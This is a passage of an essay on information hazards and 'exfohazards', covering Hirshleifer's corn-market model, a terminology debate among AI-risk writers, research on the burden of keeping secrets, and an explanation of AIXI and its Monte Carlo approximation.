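He imagines a community of identical people who each have 100 units of corn now. Next year, each will have 200 units if the year is good (probability 0.6) and 80 if it is bad. They can trade claims to next year's corn that pay out only in a good year or only in a bad one. A claim to one unit costs 0.3 units of today's corn if it pays out in a good year and 0.5 if it pays out in a bad one. The bad-year claim costs more, even though a bad year is less likely, because corn would be scarcer then.

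Suppose one person secretly learns that the year will be good. His 80 bad-year claims are now worthless, but nobody else knows this, so he sells them for 40 and buys another 133.3 good-year claims. He ends up with 333.3 units next year instead of 200. If he learns instead that the year will be bad, he sells his 200 good-year claims for 60, buys 120 bad-year claims and has 200 units instead of 80. Under the utility function Hirshleifer assumes, the chance to find out secretly raises his expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. His entire gain comes at other people's expense, because the harvest is the same size whatever he knows.

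If everybody finds out before trading, nobody buys the worthless claims. Prices adjust and each person eats his own harvest, 200 units in a good year and 80 in a bad one, as he would have without the news. Expected utility stays at 9.54. The community should therefore pay nothing for the information, even though any one member would pay a good deal for it.

Information can also make the community worse off. If some people start with more good-year corn and others with more bad-year corn, they can all reduce their risk by trading. Announcing which kind of year it will be before the market opens makes this impossible, because no one will give up valuable claims for worthless ones. Hirshleifer concludes that a community of risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded.

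Economists now call this the Hirshleifer effect. They usually explain it with insurance, although Hirshleifer's own model is about corn. For example, once everybody knows who has a disease, it is too late for people to insure one another against having it. Denderski and Stoltenberg (2017), in *Risk sharing with private and public information*, call it the conventional view that better information about people's future incomes removes opportunities for insurance in advance.

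An example with two farmers shows how each person's interest in knowing can leave both worse off. Exactly one of their farms will flood, and each is equally likely to. The dry farm will yield 100 and the flooded farm nothing. If the farmers agree beforehand to split the harvest, each is sure of 50. If the utility of a harvest is its square root, a certain 50 is worth 7.07, while an even chance of 100 or nothing is worth only 5.

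Suppose one farmer secretly learns which farm will flood. If it is his own, he signs the agreement and each farmer gets 50. If it is the other farm, he refuses to sign and gets 100, while the other farmer gets nothing. If both farmers learn which farm will flood, the one with the dry farm refuses to share. The expected utilities are as follows, with the first farmer's given first.

| | Second farmer doesn't learn | Second farmer learns |
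|---|---|---|
| **First farmer doesn't learn** | 7.07, 7.07 | 3.54, 8.54 |
| **First farmer learns** | 8.54, 3.54 | 5, 5 |

Each farmer does better by learning, whatever the other does, but both are worse off when both learn than when neither does. The table assumes that an uninformed farmer doesn't get suspicious when the other is keen to sign. Neither farmer is malicious, and the information is accurate. It does damage only because it arrives before they have made a binding agreement.

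Yudkowsky has suggested, in a reply to the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, that only humans, causal decision theorists and "other such weird creatures" suffer this sort of collective harm. The farmers may illustrate his point. If each had the updateless policy of sharing the harvest whatever he later learned, and each knew this about the other, the news would do no harm. But that requires a good deal of mutual knowledge, and it wouldn't help against somebody who wants to cause a disaster.

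Spreading information can also do good that keeping it private can't. In another version of the corn model, each person can give up one unit of corn now to produce either 25 more units in a good year or 24 more in a bad one. At the original prices, the bad-year crop is worth 12 and the good-year crop 7.5, so everybody plants for a bad year. Even someone who secretly knows that the year will be good plants for a bad one, because he can sell his useless claims to bad-year corn to people who don't know. Everybody plants the right crop only when the information is public. Similarly, if the two farmers could build a flood wall, knowing where to put it might be worth more to them than the insurance they lose.

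*The Two Faces of Information* (Gaballo and Ordoñez, 2021) models both effects in an economy where nobody can write contracts that pay out only if things go badly. People can still protect themselves by selling some of their risky assets before anyone knows what the assets are worth, or by adjusting how much they work once they do know. Public information prevents such sales but helps people adjust their work. In one of the paper's examples, people who learn where a disease is common can protect their health, but the price of their homes may fall. Publication is good overall if people gain more from adjusting their work than from trading away their risk. If trading matters more, the community is better off without the information, even if it is free and perfectly precise, but individuals will still use it if they get it.

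We also shouldn't expect people with valuable information to keep it to themselves. In the corn model, a person who secretly knows that the year will be good can put his whole wealth of 200 into good-year claims at 0.3. If he then makes the news public, the price rises to 0.5 and his wealth to 333.3. Hirshleifer notes that he therefore has every incentive to publicise the news once he has placed his bet. Hirshleifer counts this in favour of speculation when publicity leads to better planting, but the same incentive would apply to information that does harm when it spreads.

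### A thousand people

In the corn market, one person's secret knowledge transfers wealth without destroying any. An exfohazard is worse because other people lose more than the person who learns it gains.

Take a community of 1,000 people and a piece of information that gives anyone who learns it a gain of 1, but costs each of the other 999 people 0.01. If *k* people know it, then

position of each person who knows = 1 − 0.01(*k* − 1)

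position of each person who doesn't = −0.01*k*

However many people already know, one more person who learns gains exactly 1, because the harm she suffers comes from other people's knowledge and she can't avoid it by staying ignorant. But her learning harms the other 999 people by a total of 9.99, for a net loss of 8.99. If everybody learns, each person gains 1 and loses 9.99, and ends up at −8.99.

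Each of these people would say yes if asked individually whether they would like to know, but if asked to choose between everybody knowing and nobody knowing, they would all choose nobody. This is why the "Don't tell me that" test gives the right result here. Each person would pay up to 1 to hear the information, and up to 8.99 to guarantee that nobody in the community, herself included, ever hears it.

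In the example, each additional person who knows the information adds the same amount of harm, but with a weapon the harm depends mostly on whether anybody uses it at all. If each person who knew the household method had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of using it, the chance that somebody would use it would be about 1% if ten people knew and 63% if a thousand did. The first few hundred people would add more risk than the last few hundred, because somebody would probably have used the method before the last few hundred learned it.

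Information can also harm a group whose members all want the same thing. In an example of Taylor's, Alice and Bob want to meet for coffee but can't communicate, and the only café they know is Carol's, so they both go there. Then Derek advertises his equally good café on a billboard, and both of them see it. If each now chooses at random, they will miss each other half the time. If Alice alone had seen the billboard, and known that Bob hadn't, she would still have gone to Carol's and it would have done no harm. Taylor isn't fully satisfied with the example. Alice and Bob would both go to Derek's café if it were much better and both ignore it if it were much worse, so the harm depends on the two cafés being about equally good.

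### Widely known or leaked

Yudkowsky proposed the word in a post about information that is collectively destructive if many people know it. Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*, uses it the same way, for information that isn't dangerous for individuals to know but "becomes dangerous if widely known". His main example is an insight into how to make AI systems more capable.

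Others use the word for any information that should stay inside a group. A commenter on *Publishing alignment research and exfohazards*, a post about AI safety research, calls it a quicker way to say "information that should not be leaked". *Can knowledge hurt you*, an explainer on the EA Forum, equates exfohazards with what Sandberg calls "external information hazards", which would let someone cause harm through malice or incompetence. It gives classified military plans and corporate trade secrets as examples.

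The company doesn't want its trade secret to leak, but if that happens, competitors may copy the process and lower their prices, and customers may gain more than the company loses. Such a secret isn't collectively destructive, and it isn't an exfohazard under the definition adopted earlier, which requires net harm. The household weapon, by contrast, would be catastrophic if many people knew about it, but there may also be no group in which it is safe, because one reckless member is enough to cause harm.

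The phrase "safe inside the group" is also ambiguous, because information can be safe for the people who hold it and still harm outsiders. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 people know the information. Each of them is 0.51 better off than if nobody knew, and each of the 950 outsiders is 0.50 worse off. The insiders can truthfully say that the information does them no harm and that they would suffer if it got out, since each additional knower reduces their gain, which reaches zero at 101 knowers and then becomes a loss. But the outsiders have already lost 475 in total, while the insiders have gained 25.5. A group may therefore sincerely want to contain information that it should not have in the first place.

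A group may not be able to contain such information. Another commenter on *Publishing alignment research and exfohazards* says researchers should be asking how to keep it from the intelligence services of rival superpowers, but tend to imagine leaks as naive newcomers posting on Twitter. The commenter doubts that any website, security protocol or vetting method available to the researchers would stop a determined government. If so, they would be keeping the information from the public while some of the world's most capable and dangerous organisations had it. Information of this kind might do harm even if it spreads to only one more government.

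Members of the group can also do damage without telling anybody. Ruthenis mentions that someone who hears of an exfohazard in confidence might use it to speed up their own AI research. They might also drift towards work that leads them to derive it again, then believe they found it independently and are free to publish it.

### Objections to the word

Several readers of Yudkowsky's post replied that Bostrom's paper had already settled what "infohazard" means and that redefining it would only cause confusion. But most of these readers wanted the word for cases like smallpox, and as another commenter pointed out, Bostrom's sense is much broader. It includes the job applicant who loses to a better-informed rival, where there may be no net harm at all. That Bostrom's sense came first is therefore a good reason to keep a broad term, but not to give the short word to collectively destructive information.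 Using the word broadly also leaves both narrower kinds without a name. eukaryote, who raised the objection about usage in biodefence, takes roughly this position and would like separate words for the narrower kinds.

A commenter called Buck had a more practical objection. He argued that collectively destructive information is the more important idea and comes up more often, so it should have the familiar word, and information that harms its knower should get the new one. Taylor offers some support for his claim about usage, recalling that Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, often used "infohazard" for dangerous technological secrets, although knowing them would not have harmed anyone there. Another commenter adds that the ambiguity rarely causes trouble, since everyone knows what he means if he says that writing about a certain AI deployment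 is "infohazardous".

The main reply to Buck's proposal is that newcomers often learn the word "infohazard" from fiction, where it means information that harms its knower. One reader thought it would be hard to get scholars to change their terminology and even harder to get novelists to. Even if every novelist switched to "cognitohazard", people who didn't know about the distinction would probably assume the two words meant the same thing. Another reader thought "cognitohazard" suits things that disrupt one's thinking but sounds odd for a spoiler, and suggested giving up "infohazard" altogether. Buck's proposal is reasonable among specialists but works less well for general readers, who may hear that a virus sequence is an infohazard and conclude that reading it is dangerous.

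In his exchange with Taylor, Yudkowsky notes that English already has a word, "secret", for information that A would rather B didn't know because it would benefit B and harm A. A computer-game player who is building an army without her opponent's knowledge has a secret, and it would be strange to call her plan a hazard. But he thinks that knowledge which harms the group that has it is rarer and deserves a technical term. In the example of the 1,000 people, nobody wants to keep the information from one particular opponent, and each person would accept not knowing it if that meant nobody else knew it either.

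Ruthenis also sees a difference in how people treat exfohazards and personal secrets. People understand that a friend's secret is sensitive because she feels it is, and that they need her permission to repeat it. An exfohazard's danger seems to be a matter of fact, so a listener who doesn't believe it is dangerous may feel free to pass it on, even though he would have kept an ordinary secret.

The word "secret" also doesn't convey why the information should be kept from others. "Harmful information" does, and one commenter observes that "harmful info" has no more syllables than "infohazard". The only obvious reply is that the plain phrase doesn't distinguish harm to the learner from harm to everybody else. Someone who needs that distinction only once would do better to spell it out.

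### Hiding misconduct

A more serious objection is that the label could help people conceal what they have done. The commenter localdeity, partly paraphrasing Taylor, imagines an organisation whose members have made a bad mistake. A manager calls the mistake an "infohazard" and says nobody should mention it in public. This may be literally true under Bostrom's definition, since the news would harm the people responsible. But listeners may take the word to mean something that everybody agrees should stay secret. The manager can then make the stronger claim and fall back on the much weaker one if anyone challenges him.

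localdeity's other example is a church that learns that one of its priests molested children twenty years ago. Somebody argues that the news would be an infohazard for churchgoers, because it would break their hearts and some would lose their faith. If challenged, he can retreat to saying that the news would cause distress and that the church should think carefully before releasing it. localdeity concedes that people made such arguments long before the word existed but thinks that it makes them easier and gives the speaker some deniability. The suggested remedy is to hear an unqualified "infohazard" as "information that I want suppressed", and to demand reasons.

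Another commenter disputed this. The trouble isn't specific to this word, because the church's defender could just as easily use any word that everybody agreed meant "information whose spread harms the community". Telling somebody that his vocabulary suggests he is corrupt also isn't very persuasive. It is better to set the word aside and ask him who would be harmed and how.

This answer seems right about the word, but it doesn't fully deal with Taylor's argument, which is about trust. She observes that cult leaders often withhold information from followers, supposedly for the followers' good, and that the followers need this information to judge whether the leaders are telling the truth. She also describes a large technology company that doesn't let its engineers read the European privacy law, the GDPR, and has lawyers write guidelines for them instead. This may well help the engineers do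 their jobs, but it also lets the company claim that it isn't knowingly breaking the law.

The narrower word "exfohazard" helps a little because it requires net harm to people in general, so a manager who uses it has to claim more than that the news would embarrass him. In the church example the claim would probably be false, because parents who know about the priest can protect their children. But an outsider can't easily check a claim of net harm without seeing the information, and the person making the claim may have the most to lose. A sceptical adult can offer to take the risk of looking at an infohazard herself, but that offer doesn't address the danger of an exfohazard, which is to other people.

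Two commenters therefore wanted some sign of good faith. One said he wouldn't believe anybody who called something a hazard but didn't want protection from it himself. The other argued that whoever declares an exfohazard should avoid learning it, as if it were an infohazard, because otherwise he may be keeping useful information to himself for selfish reasons while telling himself that he is keeping others safe.

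This rule has some merit. In the example of the 1,000 people, a person who refuses to learn the information gives up a gain of 1, which shows that he is sincere, though he could still be wrong about the danger. Wanting to know the information doesn't count against a person's claim that it is dangerous to spread, since an exfohazard by definition does not harm the person who knows it. The rule would also be impractical in many cases. The person who discovers an exfohazard already knows it, and somebody developing a smallpox vaccine may need the sequence. A weaker rule, that people who want to keep information from others should explain what they themselves gain by knowing it, would keep most of the benefit.

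### Who uses the word

Since 2022, "exfohazard" seems to have caught on only among some people who write about AI risk, though the evidence is mostly a few titles and remarks. Almost six months after Yudkowsky's post, one commenter still mostly heard people using "infohazard" in the original way. eukaryote had never heard "exfohazard" before coming across the post, but another reader reported using it a lot. Ruthenis used it in the title of a December 2022 post, *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, and in another title a year later.

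The older usage seems to have survived outside this circle. The EA Forum page on information hazards still followed it in September 2026, though the site also hosts the explainer that uses "exfohazard". The 2026 proposal for "infohazard" committees also follows the older usage, even though the committees would mostly consider information that harms only when it spreads.

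## Cases that fit both descriptions or neither

One can classify a piece of information by asking two questions. Suppose Ann might learn it, and Ben might learn it after her.

- *The learner question:* if Ann learns it and nobody else's knowledge changes, is she worse off?
- *The spread question:* if Ben then learns it too, and Ann's knowledge stays the same, do people other than Ben lose more than he gains?

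There are four possible pairs of answers.

| Does the learner lose? | Do others lose when one more person learns? | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Neither hazard | A bus timetable |
| Yes | No | Infohazard | The ending of a novel, for somebody halfway through it |
| No | Yes | Exfohazard | The smallpox sequence, for somebody who would never use it |
| Yes | Yes | Harmful on both counts | An easy recipe for an addictive drug, for a recovering addict who would take it and sell it |

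The drug recipe is an infohazard for the addict, so it isn't strictly an exfohazard for him, though it is one for a dealer who would sell the drug but not use it. Specifying whose knowledge is in question removes the apparent overlap here and in many other hard cases, though not all.

### Knowledge that makes its holder a target

Bostrom defines a *knowing-too-much hazard* as a risk that having some information will make a person a potential target or an object of dislike. His main example is the death of Stalin's second wife, Nadezhda Alliluyeva, who had misgivings about the Communist Party's purges and the accompanying famine. She apparently killed herself in 1932 after a quarrel with Stalin. Officials attributed her death to appendicitis because people might have seen a suicide as a rebuke to him. The people who had found the body and knew the truth were now in grave danger. After a trial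 supposedly about something else, the state later executed two doctors who had refused to sign the false death certificate.

The doctors would have been safer if they had never learned how she died, so the information was hazardous to the people who learned it. They were in danger only because the regime knew that they knew. Their refusal to sign probably mattered too, and Bostrom doesn't say what happened to anyone who did sign.

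The answer to the spread question is probably no. If all of Moscow had heard the truth, Stalin would have lost face, but the doctors might have been safer, because killing them would no longer have protected a secret. The cause of death was therefore an infohazard for a few people at a particular time, and anyone can read about it today without risk.

Witch hunts are harder to classify. Bostrom suggests that a woman's *alleged* knowledge of the occult or of birth control may have put her at greater risk of an accusation. Accusers acted on what they thought a woman knew, so she could die knowing nothing or escape by hiding her knowledge well. Learning about birth control harmed a woman only if it made an accusation more likely. If accusers were no better than chance at identifying the women who knew, the information wasn't an infohazard, even though women died because they were suspected of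 having it. The classification therefore depends on how suspicion worked, as well as on who the woman was and when she lived.

An exfohazard can also make its holder a target. The discoverer of Yudkowsky's household nuclear weapon is safe as long as nobody suspects that she has the method. If a government or criminal gang finds out, they may come after her, even if the method has not spread.

### The burden of keeping quiet

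Someone who takes an exfohazard seriously has to keep it secret. If keeping secrets makes people unhappy, an exfohazard may also harm its holder.

In *The Experience of Secrecy* (2017), Slepian, Chun and Mason analysed more than 13,000 secrets across ten studies. They define secrecy as an intention to conceal something, so a person can have a secret even when alone. They drew up a list of 38 common kinds of secret, such as lies, infidelities and money problems, from 2,000 people's descriptions of their own. In each of two studies, 200 people went through the list online. For each secret they currently had, they estimated how often in the past 30 days they had hidden it in conversation, and how often they had found themselves thinking about it when they were away from anyone they were hiding it from.

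People hid a secret an average of 1.77 times in one study and 2.44 times in the other, but their minds wandered to it 4.24 and 4.82 times. The more often they thought about a secret, the more they said it had harmed their well-being. How often they had to hide it made no detectable difference to the harm they reported.

Part of this unhappiness may come from the experience behind the secret, such as an affair, rather than from keeping it secret. One of the studies therefore compared current secrets with former ones. People thought about current secrets more often, and this accounted for a difference in well-being of only about 0.04 points on a scale from −6 to 6.

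These studies covered personal secrets but not those kept for others. The difference probably matters, because Slepian (2024) reports in a later review that secrets people consider immoral cause the most shame. Someone who keeps a virus sequence secret has nothing to be ashamed of, though she may still feel isolated.

Secrets that people keep for an employer are a closer comparison. In one study from *Secrets at work* (Slepian, Anicich and Halevy, 2024), 592 British and American employees reported on 3,046 such secrets, about things like future products and coming layoffs. Secrets they still had to keep made them feel slightly more isolated than former ones did, but also slightly higher in status. A week later, they didn't rate the current secrets as clearly more stressful than the former ones, although secrets that made them feel isolated tended to be more stressful.

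In another study, 460 employees recalled either an employer's secret or something a coworker had confided in them. The average isolation score was 1.96 for the coworker's secret, 2.34 for an employer's secret they kept only from outsiders, and 2.78 for one they also had to keep from some colleagues. Employers' secrets caused more stress but also gave people a stronger sense of status and meaning.

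The stress doesn't seem to be large in ordinary jobs. *Secrets at work* also uses a survey of 8,419 US federal employees, about 35% of whom had to keep national security information secret or had signed a non-disclosure agreement. The simple correlation between secrecy and work stress was practically zero (0.009), though Slepian and colleagues report that their full analysis found a link. *How Much Is It Weighing on You?*, which tests a questionnaire about the burden of secrets, found that people with more burdensome secrets were worse off in several ways at the time. But it found no link over time between burden and how meaningful or fulfilling people found their lives.

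For most people, then, holding an exfohazard is probably a modest burden, and a sense of status or meaning may make up for it. The burden also depends on the holder's attitude. A virus sequence is just a string of letters, and someone who saves it in a file and forgets about it isn't burdened. It burdens a person only if she believes other people would suffer if it got out and feels bound to keep quiet. If the burden outweighs what she gains by knowing the sequence, it is both an exfohazard and an infohazard for her, but this doesn't make it an infohazard for everyone else.

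According to Slepian, confiding in the right person is one of the best ways to cope with a secret, and it typically goes better than people expect. But if the secret is an exfohazard, confiding in someone spreads it. Slepian adds that confidants who find a secret morally objectionable are more likely to reveal it to a third party as a punishment. Confiding may also burden the confidant. An article from the University of Melbourne describes research by Katharine Greenaway and Slepian in which people were keeping an average of almost 17 secrets for others. Being trusted with these secrets brought people closer to those who had confided in them, but it was also a strain.

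People who agree to hear a secret may not expect this strain. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes an experiment from *Secrets at work* in which more than 770 people read hypothetical job advertisements. When a job involved highly confidential information, they expected it to bring more isolation, status and meaning, but not more stress.

### When the people who learn are the ones who suffer

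Information about a suicide method does no direct harm to most people who come across it, but it can be deadly to someone in a crisis. If a thousand more people learn about the method, a few of them may be vulnerable, and the total harm increases.

Information about a suicide method looks like an exfohazard, and the definition seems to allow it, because the information doesn't harm a doctor who knows it but does net harm if it spreads to the public. However, when someone learns the smallpox sequence and misuses it, nearly all the victims are other people, whereas the direct harm from learning a suicide method is to the learner. The total harm grows with spread because more vulnerable people learn the method, just as a spoiler on the front page of a newspaper disappoints more readers than one in a private letter. The method is therefore an infohazard for vulnerable people. The spread question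 gives this result because it counts only losses to people other than the new learner.

Still, a warning doesn't work here, though it is enough for most spoilers. A person in a crisis may be looking for the method, and a warning may even help her find it. Keeping the information from her makes more sense, although that is how people usually deal with exfohazards.

A suicide also harms other people, most obviously the family, and may lead to further suicides. Under role model hazards, Bostrom mentions the "Werther effect", named after the wave of suicides among young men after Goethe published a novel in 1774, and cites several studies that link media reports of high-profile suicides to imitation. If one death leads to others, the answer to the spread question may also be yes, and the information is harmful on both counts. However, this evidence is about reports of particular deaths and may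 not apply to information about methods.

### When misuse could kill everyone

Suppose that anyone who used a certain technique would kill the whole population. If a reckless person learned it, its discoverer would die along with everyone else, so the technique may seem to harm her too.

But what endangers her is other people's knowledge. If that stays fixed, her own learning adds only the chance that she will cause the disaster herself, on purpose or by accident. Call this chance *p*. Let *g* be what she gains by knowing the technique, and *L* what each person loses by dying. Then

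change for the learner = *g* − *pL*

change for each other person = −*pL*

In a community of 1,000 people, with *g* = 1 and *L* = 10,000, the learner is 0.9 better off for knowing if *p* is 1 in 100,000, while the other 999 people lose 99.9 in total. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, she is 9 worse off and the others lose 9,990 in total. The learner is worse off for knowing when *p* exceeds *g*/*L*, which here is 1 in 10,000.

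The technique is therefore an exfohazard for a careful person, but for a careless one it is harmful both to them and to others. Careless people often think they are careful, so they may want to learn the technique even though it would be bad for them too.

The calculation leaves out leaks, because the learner question assumes that nobody else finds out. Suppose the careful person has a 1 in 100 chance of letting the technique slip to somebody who has a 1 in 100 chance of using it. This adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of disaster and another 1 to her expected loss, which leaves her 0.1 worse off overall. She would then have a selfish reason not to learn the technique, even though it is still an exfohazard for her by the test. Anyone deciding whether to hear about such a technique should consider the chance of a leak as well as the answer to the learner question.

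### Who else knows

Some information does harm when only some people have it, but not when everyone does. Bostrom gives the example of used cars, where the seller often knows more than the buyer about the car's quality.

Suppose half of all used cars are good, worth 8 to their owners and 10 to buyers, and half are bad, worth 2 to their owners and 4 to buyers. If nobody can tell them apart, a car is worth 5 on average to its owner and 7 to a buyer, so the two can trade at 6 and expect to gain 1 each. Now suppose one owner secretly finds out which kind she has. She keeps a good car, worth 8 to her, and sells a bad one for 6, so she can expect 7 instead of 6. But the buyer now either gets no car or pays 6 for one worth 4. His average result falls by 2, from a gain of 1 to a loss of 1, while hers rises by only 1.

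If all the owners know whether their cars are good, and buyers realise this, buyers won't pay enough to persuade the owners of good cars to sell. Only the bad cars sell, and the average gain per car falls from 2 to 1. If buyers can also tell good cars from bad ones, every car sells again and the gain returns to 2.

The answer to the spread question is therefore yes if the next person to learn is an owner, and no if it is that owner's buyer. If we compared everybody knowing with nobody knowing, we would find no harm. The definition of an exfohazard includes the words "if it spreads" but not how far, so in this case one has to name the group that learns.

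The distinction fails in some cases where the harm comes from saying what everybody already knows. Bostrom calls this a *recognition hazard*. In his example, two gentlemen are in a small room when one of them breaks wind. Both know what has happened, and each may know that the other knows. The other man pretends not to have noticed, and after a short delay the one who broke wind remarks that the room is rather warm, which gives the other an excuse to open the window. If either mentioned the real reason, both would be embarrassed, although both already knew it.

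The two men would arguably learn something else, that the matter is now out in the open between them. But this is partly a fact about what each of them knows, so neither can learn it unless the other's knowledge also changes. The learner question therefore can't be asked about either man separately, and naming a person, a group or a moment doesn't help.

### What the reader already knows, and when

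A harmless fact can become harmful when combined with another. Bostrom mentions a burglar who knows where a family keeps its money and when they will come home. Knowing where the money is doesn't help him much if he expects somebody to be in, and knowing that the house is empty is less useful if he can't find the money. Whichever fact he learns second adds most of the risk, so which of the two is dangerous depends on what he already knows.

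The same is true of information that harms its learner. Bob's scripture, which tells him to drink sea water, endangers him only because he already believes he must obey it. Bostrom points out that the idea of a nuclear bomb also depends on other beliefs, about physics and technology. He still distinguishes the two cases, because an ideological hazard misleads somebody whose other beliefs are false or incomplete, whereas the bomb-maker's beliefs may all be true. This distinction differs from the one between harm to the learner and harm to others. If the scripture told Bob to poison the village well, telling him so would mainly harm his neighbours.

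The kind of hazard can also change with time. *Quantum of Silence*, a preprint about professional secrecy, notes that a leak can have severe consequences if it reaches "the wrong ear" or comes at the wrong time. For example, an officer may know where an army is going to land. Before the landing, the location is an exfohazard from her side's point of view, because knowing it does her no harm but her comrades may die if it gets out. If the enemy captures her and suspects that she knows, the knowledge becomes dangerous to her as well. The day after the landing, the newspapers report the location and it is no longer a hazard to anybody.

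## What a partial agent design specifies and what it leaves out

A partial agent design is an incomplete account of how to build a system that chooses actions to reach goals. How much one part helps a reader build the system depends on which other parts the reader already has. Calling such a design hazardous or harmless therefore means little without saying which parts it contains.

### The layers of a design

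In chess, for example, the ideal is to play the move that gives the best result if both sides play perfectly from then on. A program could in principle find that move by searching every possible continuation, but the search would take far too long. A *heuristic* is a shortcut that makes such a computation practical without guaranteeing the best result. Chess programs use heuristics when they look a limited number of moves ahead and then estimate how good each position is.

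An agent also has a *world model* that predicts what will happen, a *planner* that uses those predictions to choose actions, and a *learning rule* that adjusts the model to fit experience. The more detailed levels of description are the runnable code and then the trained parameters, which are numbers the system learns from experience or data, such as the value a chess program gives to a knight.

Published work can stop at any of these layers. A paper may define an ideal without giving a way to compute it, or describe a component without releasing code. The layers don't have to appear in this order, since engineers often build something that works before anyone can say what ideal it approximates.

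### The AIXI equation

One line of published work runs from the ideal down to running code. It begins with AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. The agent doesn't know what kind of environment it is in. On each turn it acts and then receives an observation and a numerical reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as possible. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write the action it picks at time *t* as

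aₜ* = argmax{aₜ} Σ{oₜrₜ} … max{aₜ₊ₘ} Σ{oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ} [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the last sum covers every program *q* for which

U(q, a₁…aₜ₊ₘ) = o₁r₁…oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ

The curly brackets show what each sum or maximum ranges over. It is easiest to read the equation from right to left.

- *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Given a program *q* and the agent's actions *a*, it outputs a series of observations *o* and rewards *r*, so each program is one hypothesis about the environment. The last sum includes only programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far, followed by one particular imagined future.
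- ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits, and 2^(−ℓ(q)) is its weight. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler hypotheses count for more.
- The square brackets contain the total reward in that imagined future, from now until *m* turns ahead.
- Each Σ over observations and rewards adds up the possible outcomes of an action, and each max assumes that the agent will choose its best action when it gets there. The argmax at the front picks the action to take now.

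Suppose only two programs fit the history so far, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the agent gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Under both programs, going left earns a reward of 1. Going right earns 0 under the shorter program and 4 under the longer one. With one turn remaining, the expected reward is 1 for left and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for right, so the agent goes left. With two turns remaining, going left both times earns 2. If the agent goes right first, it learns which program is correct and can choose the better direction on the second turn. Its total reward is then 0 + 1 = 1 under the shorter program and 4 + 4 = 8 under the longer one, for an expected total of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4, so it goes right. The equation has no separate term for curiosity, but the agent explores when it expects the information to gain it more reward than it gives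 up.

Veness and colleagues adapt a proof of Hutter's to show that if the environment is computable, the expected squared error of the ideal agent AIXI's predictions, summed over all time, is at most *K* ln 2, where *K* is the length in bits of the environment's shortest description. For an environment with a 1,000-bit description, this total never exceeds 693 however long the agent runs, so the errors must eventually become tiny.

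### Why nobody can compute it

The last sum includes infinitely many programs. Some of them run forever without producing the required output, and no general method can identify all of these in advance. Running more and more programs for longer and longer brings the estimated weights toward the true ones, but one never knows how large the remaining error is. *A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning* (2010) calls such weights "only limit-computable" and treats them as the main difficulty. It also quotes Hutter's view that AIXI, though intractable, can serve as a gold standard for research.

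Hutter described a computable version of AIXI, called AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs below a fixed length and running time and picks the output with the best provable value. But there are about 10³⁰ programs shorter than 100 bits, so this version is no more practical than the original.

Planning would be a problem even with the correct weights. In noughts and crosses, Veness and colleagues give their agent 9 actions and 19,683 possible observations. A naive search nine turns ahead would cover about 10⁴⁷ sequences, even without counting the different rewards.

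### What Veness and colleagues put in its place

Veness and colleagues offered the first practical approximation of AIXI. They replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller set of models called prediction suffix trees. They encode the agent's history as a string of bits, and each tree predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. A tree might use only the last bit if that bit was 1, for example, but the last three if it was 0. For each such context, the agent counts how often a 0 or a 1 came next. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, the probability of another 1 is

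(b + ½) / (a + b + 1)

which is 0.3 after three zeros and one 1.

The agent averages over every tree up to a maximum depth *D*, so it doesn't have to decide which one is right. It gives less weight to trees that take more bits to describe, much as AIXI gives less weight to longer programs. There are 458,330 different trees of depth 5 or less, and the experiments used depths between 32 and 96. An existing algorithm, *context tree weighting*, makes this average practical to compute. At every branching point, it gives half the weight to the hypothesis that the tree stops there and half to the hypothesis that it continues. Working from the tips to the root, it computes the exact average over all the trees in time proportional to *D*.

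For planning, they adapted *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that had already done well in computer Go. It samples futures instead of examining all of them. In each simulation, the planner tries an action, draws an outcome from the world model, and continues to the end of its horizon. It then updates the average reward for every action along the way. To decide which action to try next, it gives each one the score

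average reward so far (scaled) + C √(log T / Tₐ)

where *T* is how often the search has reached this point, *Tₐ* is how often it has tried action *a* there, and *C* is a constant. The second term is large for actions it has rarely tried, so it never abandons any of them completely. With unlimited simulations, the search would find the action that is best according to the world model.

The agent also needed heuristics with no such guarantee. AIXI can plan to the end of its life and explore exactly when exploring raises its expected reward, as in the example of left and right. That would have taken far too much computation, so Veness and colleagues fixed the agent's planning horizon at 2 to 12 turns and made it act at random with a probability that started near 1 and gradually fell.

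### How it performed

The tests were small puzzles and games whose rules the agent had to learn by playing. In "Tiger", for example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. In "Extended Tiger", the agent starts in a chair. It has to stand up before it can open a door, but it can hear the tiger only while sitting.

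The table shows how much experience and time per move the agent needed to play optimally or nearly optimally on a 2010 workstation. The last column shows its reward after Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a simpler planner, which judges each possible next action by assuming that all later actions are random.

| Problem | Turns of experience | Seconds per move | Average reward | With the simpler planner |
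|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

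The tree search added almost nothing in six of the eight problems, but in Extended Tiger the agent succeeded only with it. An average of −0.97 is about what an agent would get by listening on nearly every turn, and standing up appears pointless if the planner assumes random actions will follow. So even with the same world model, the value of the tree search depended on the problem.

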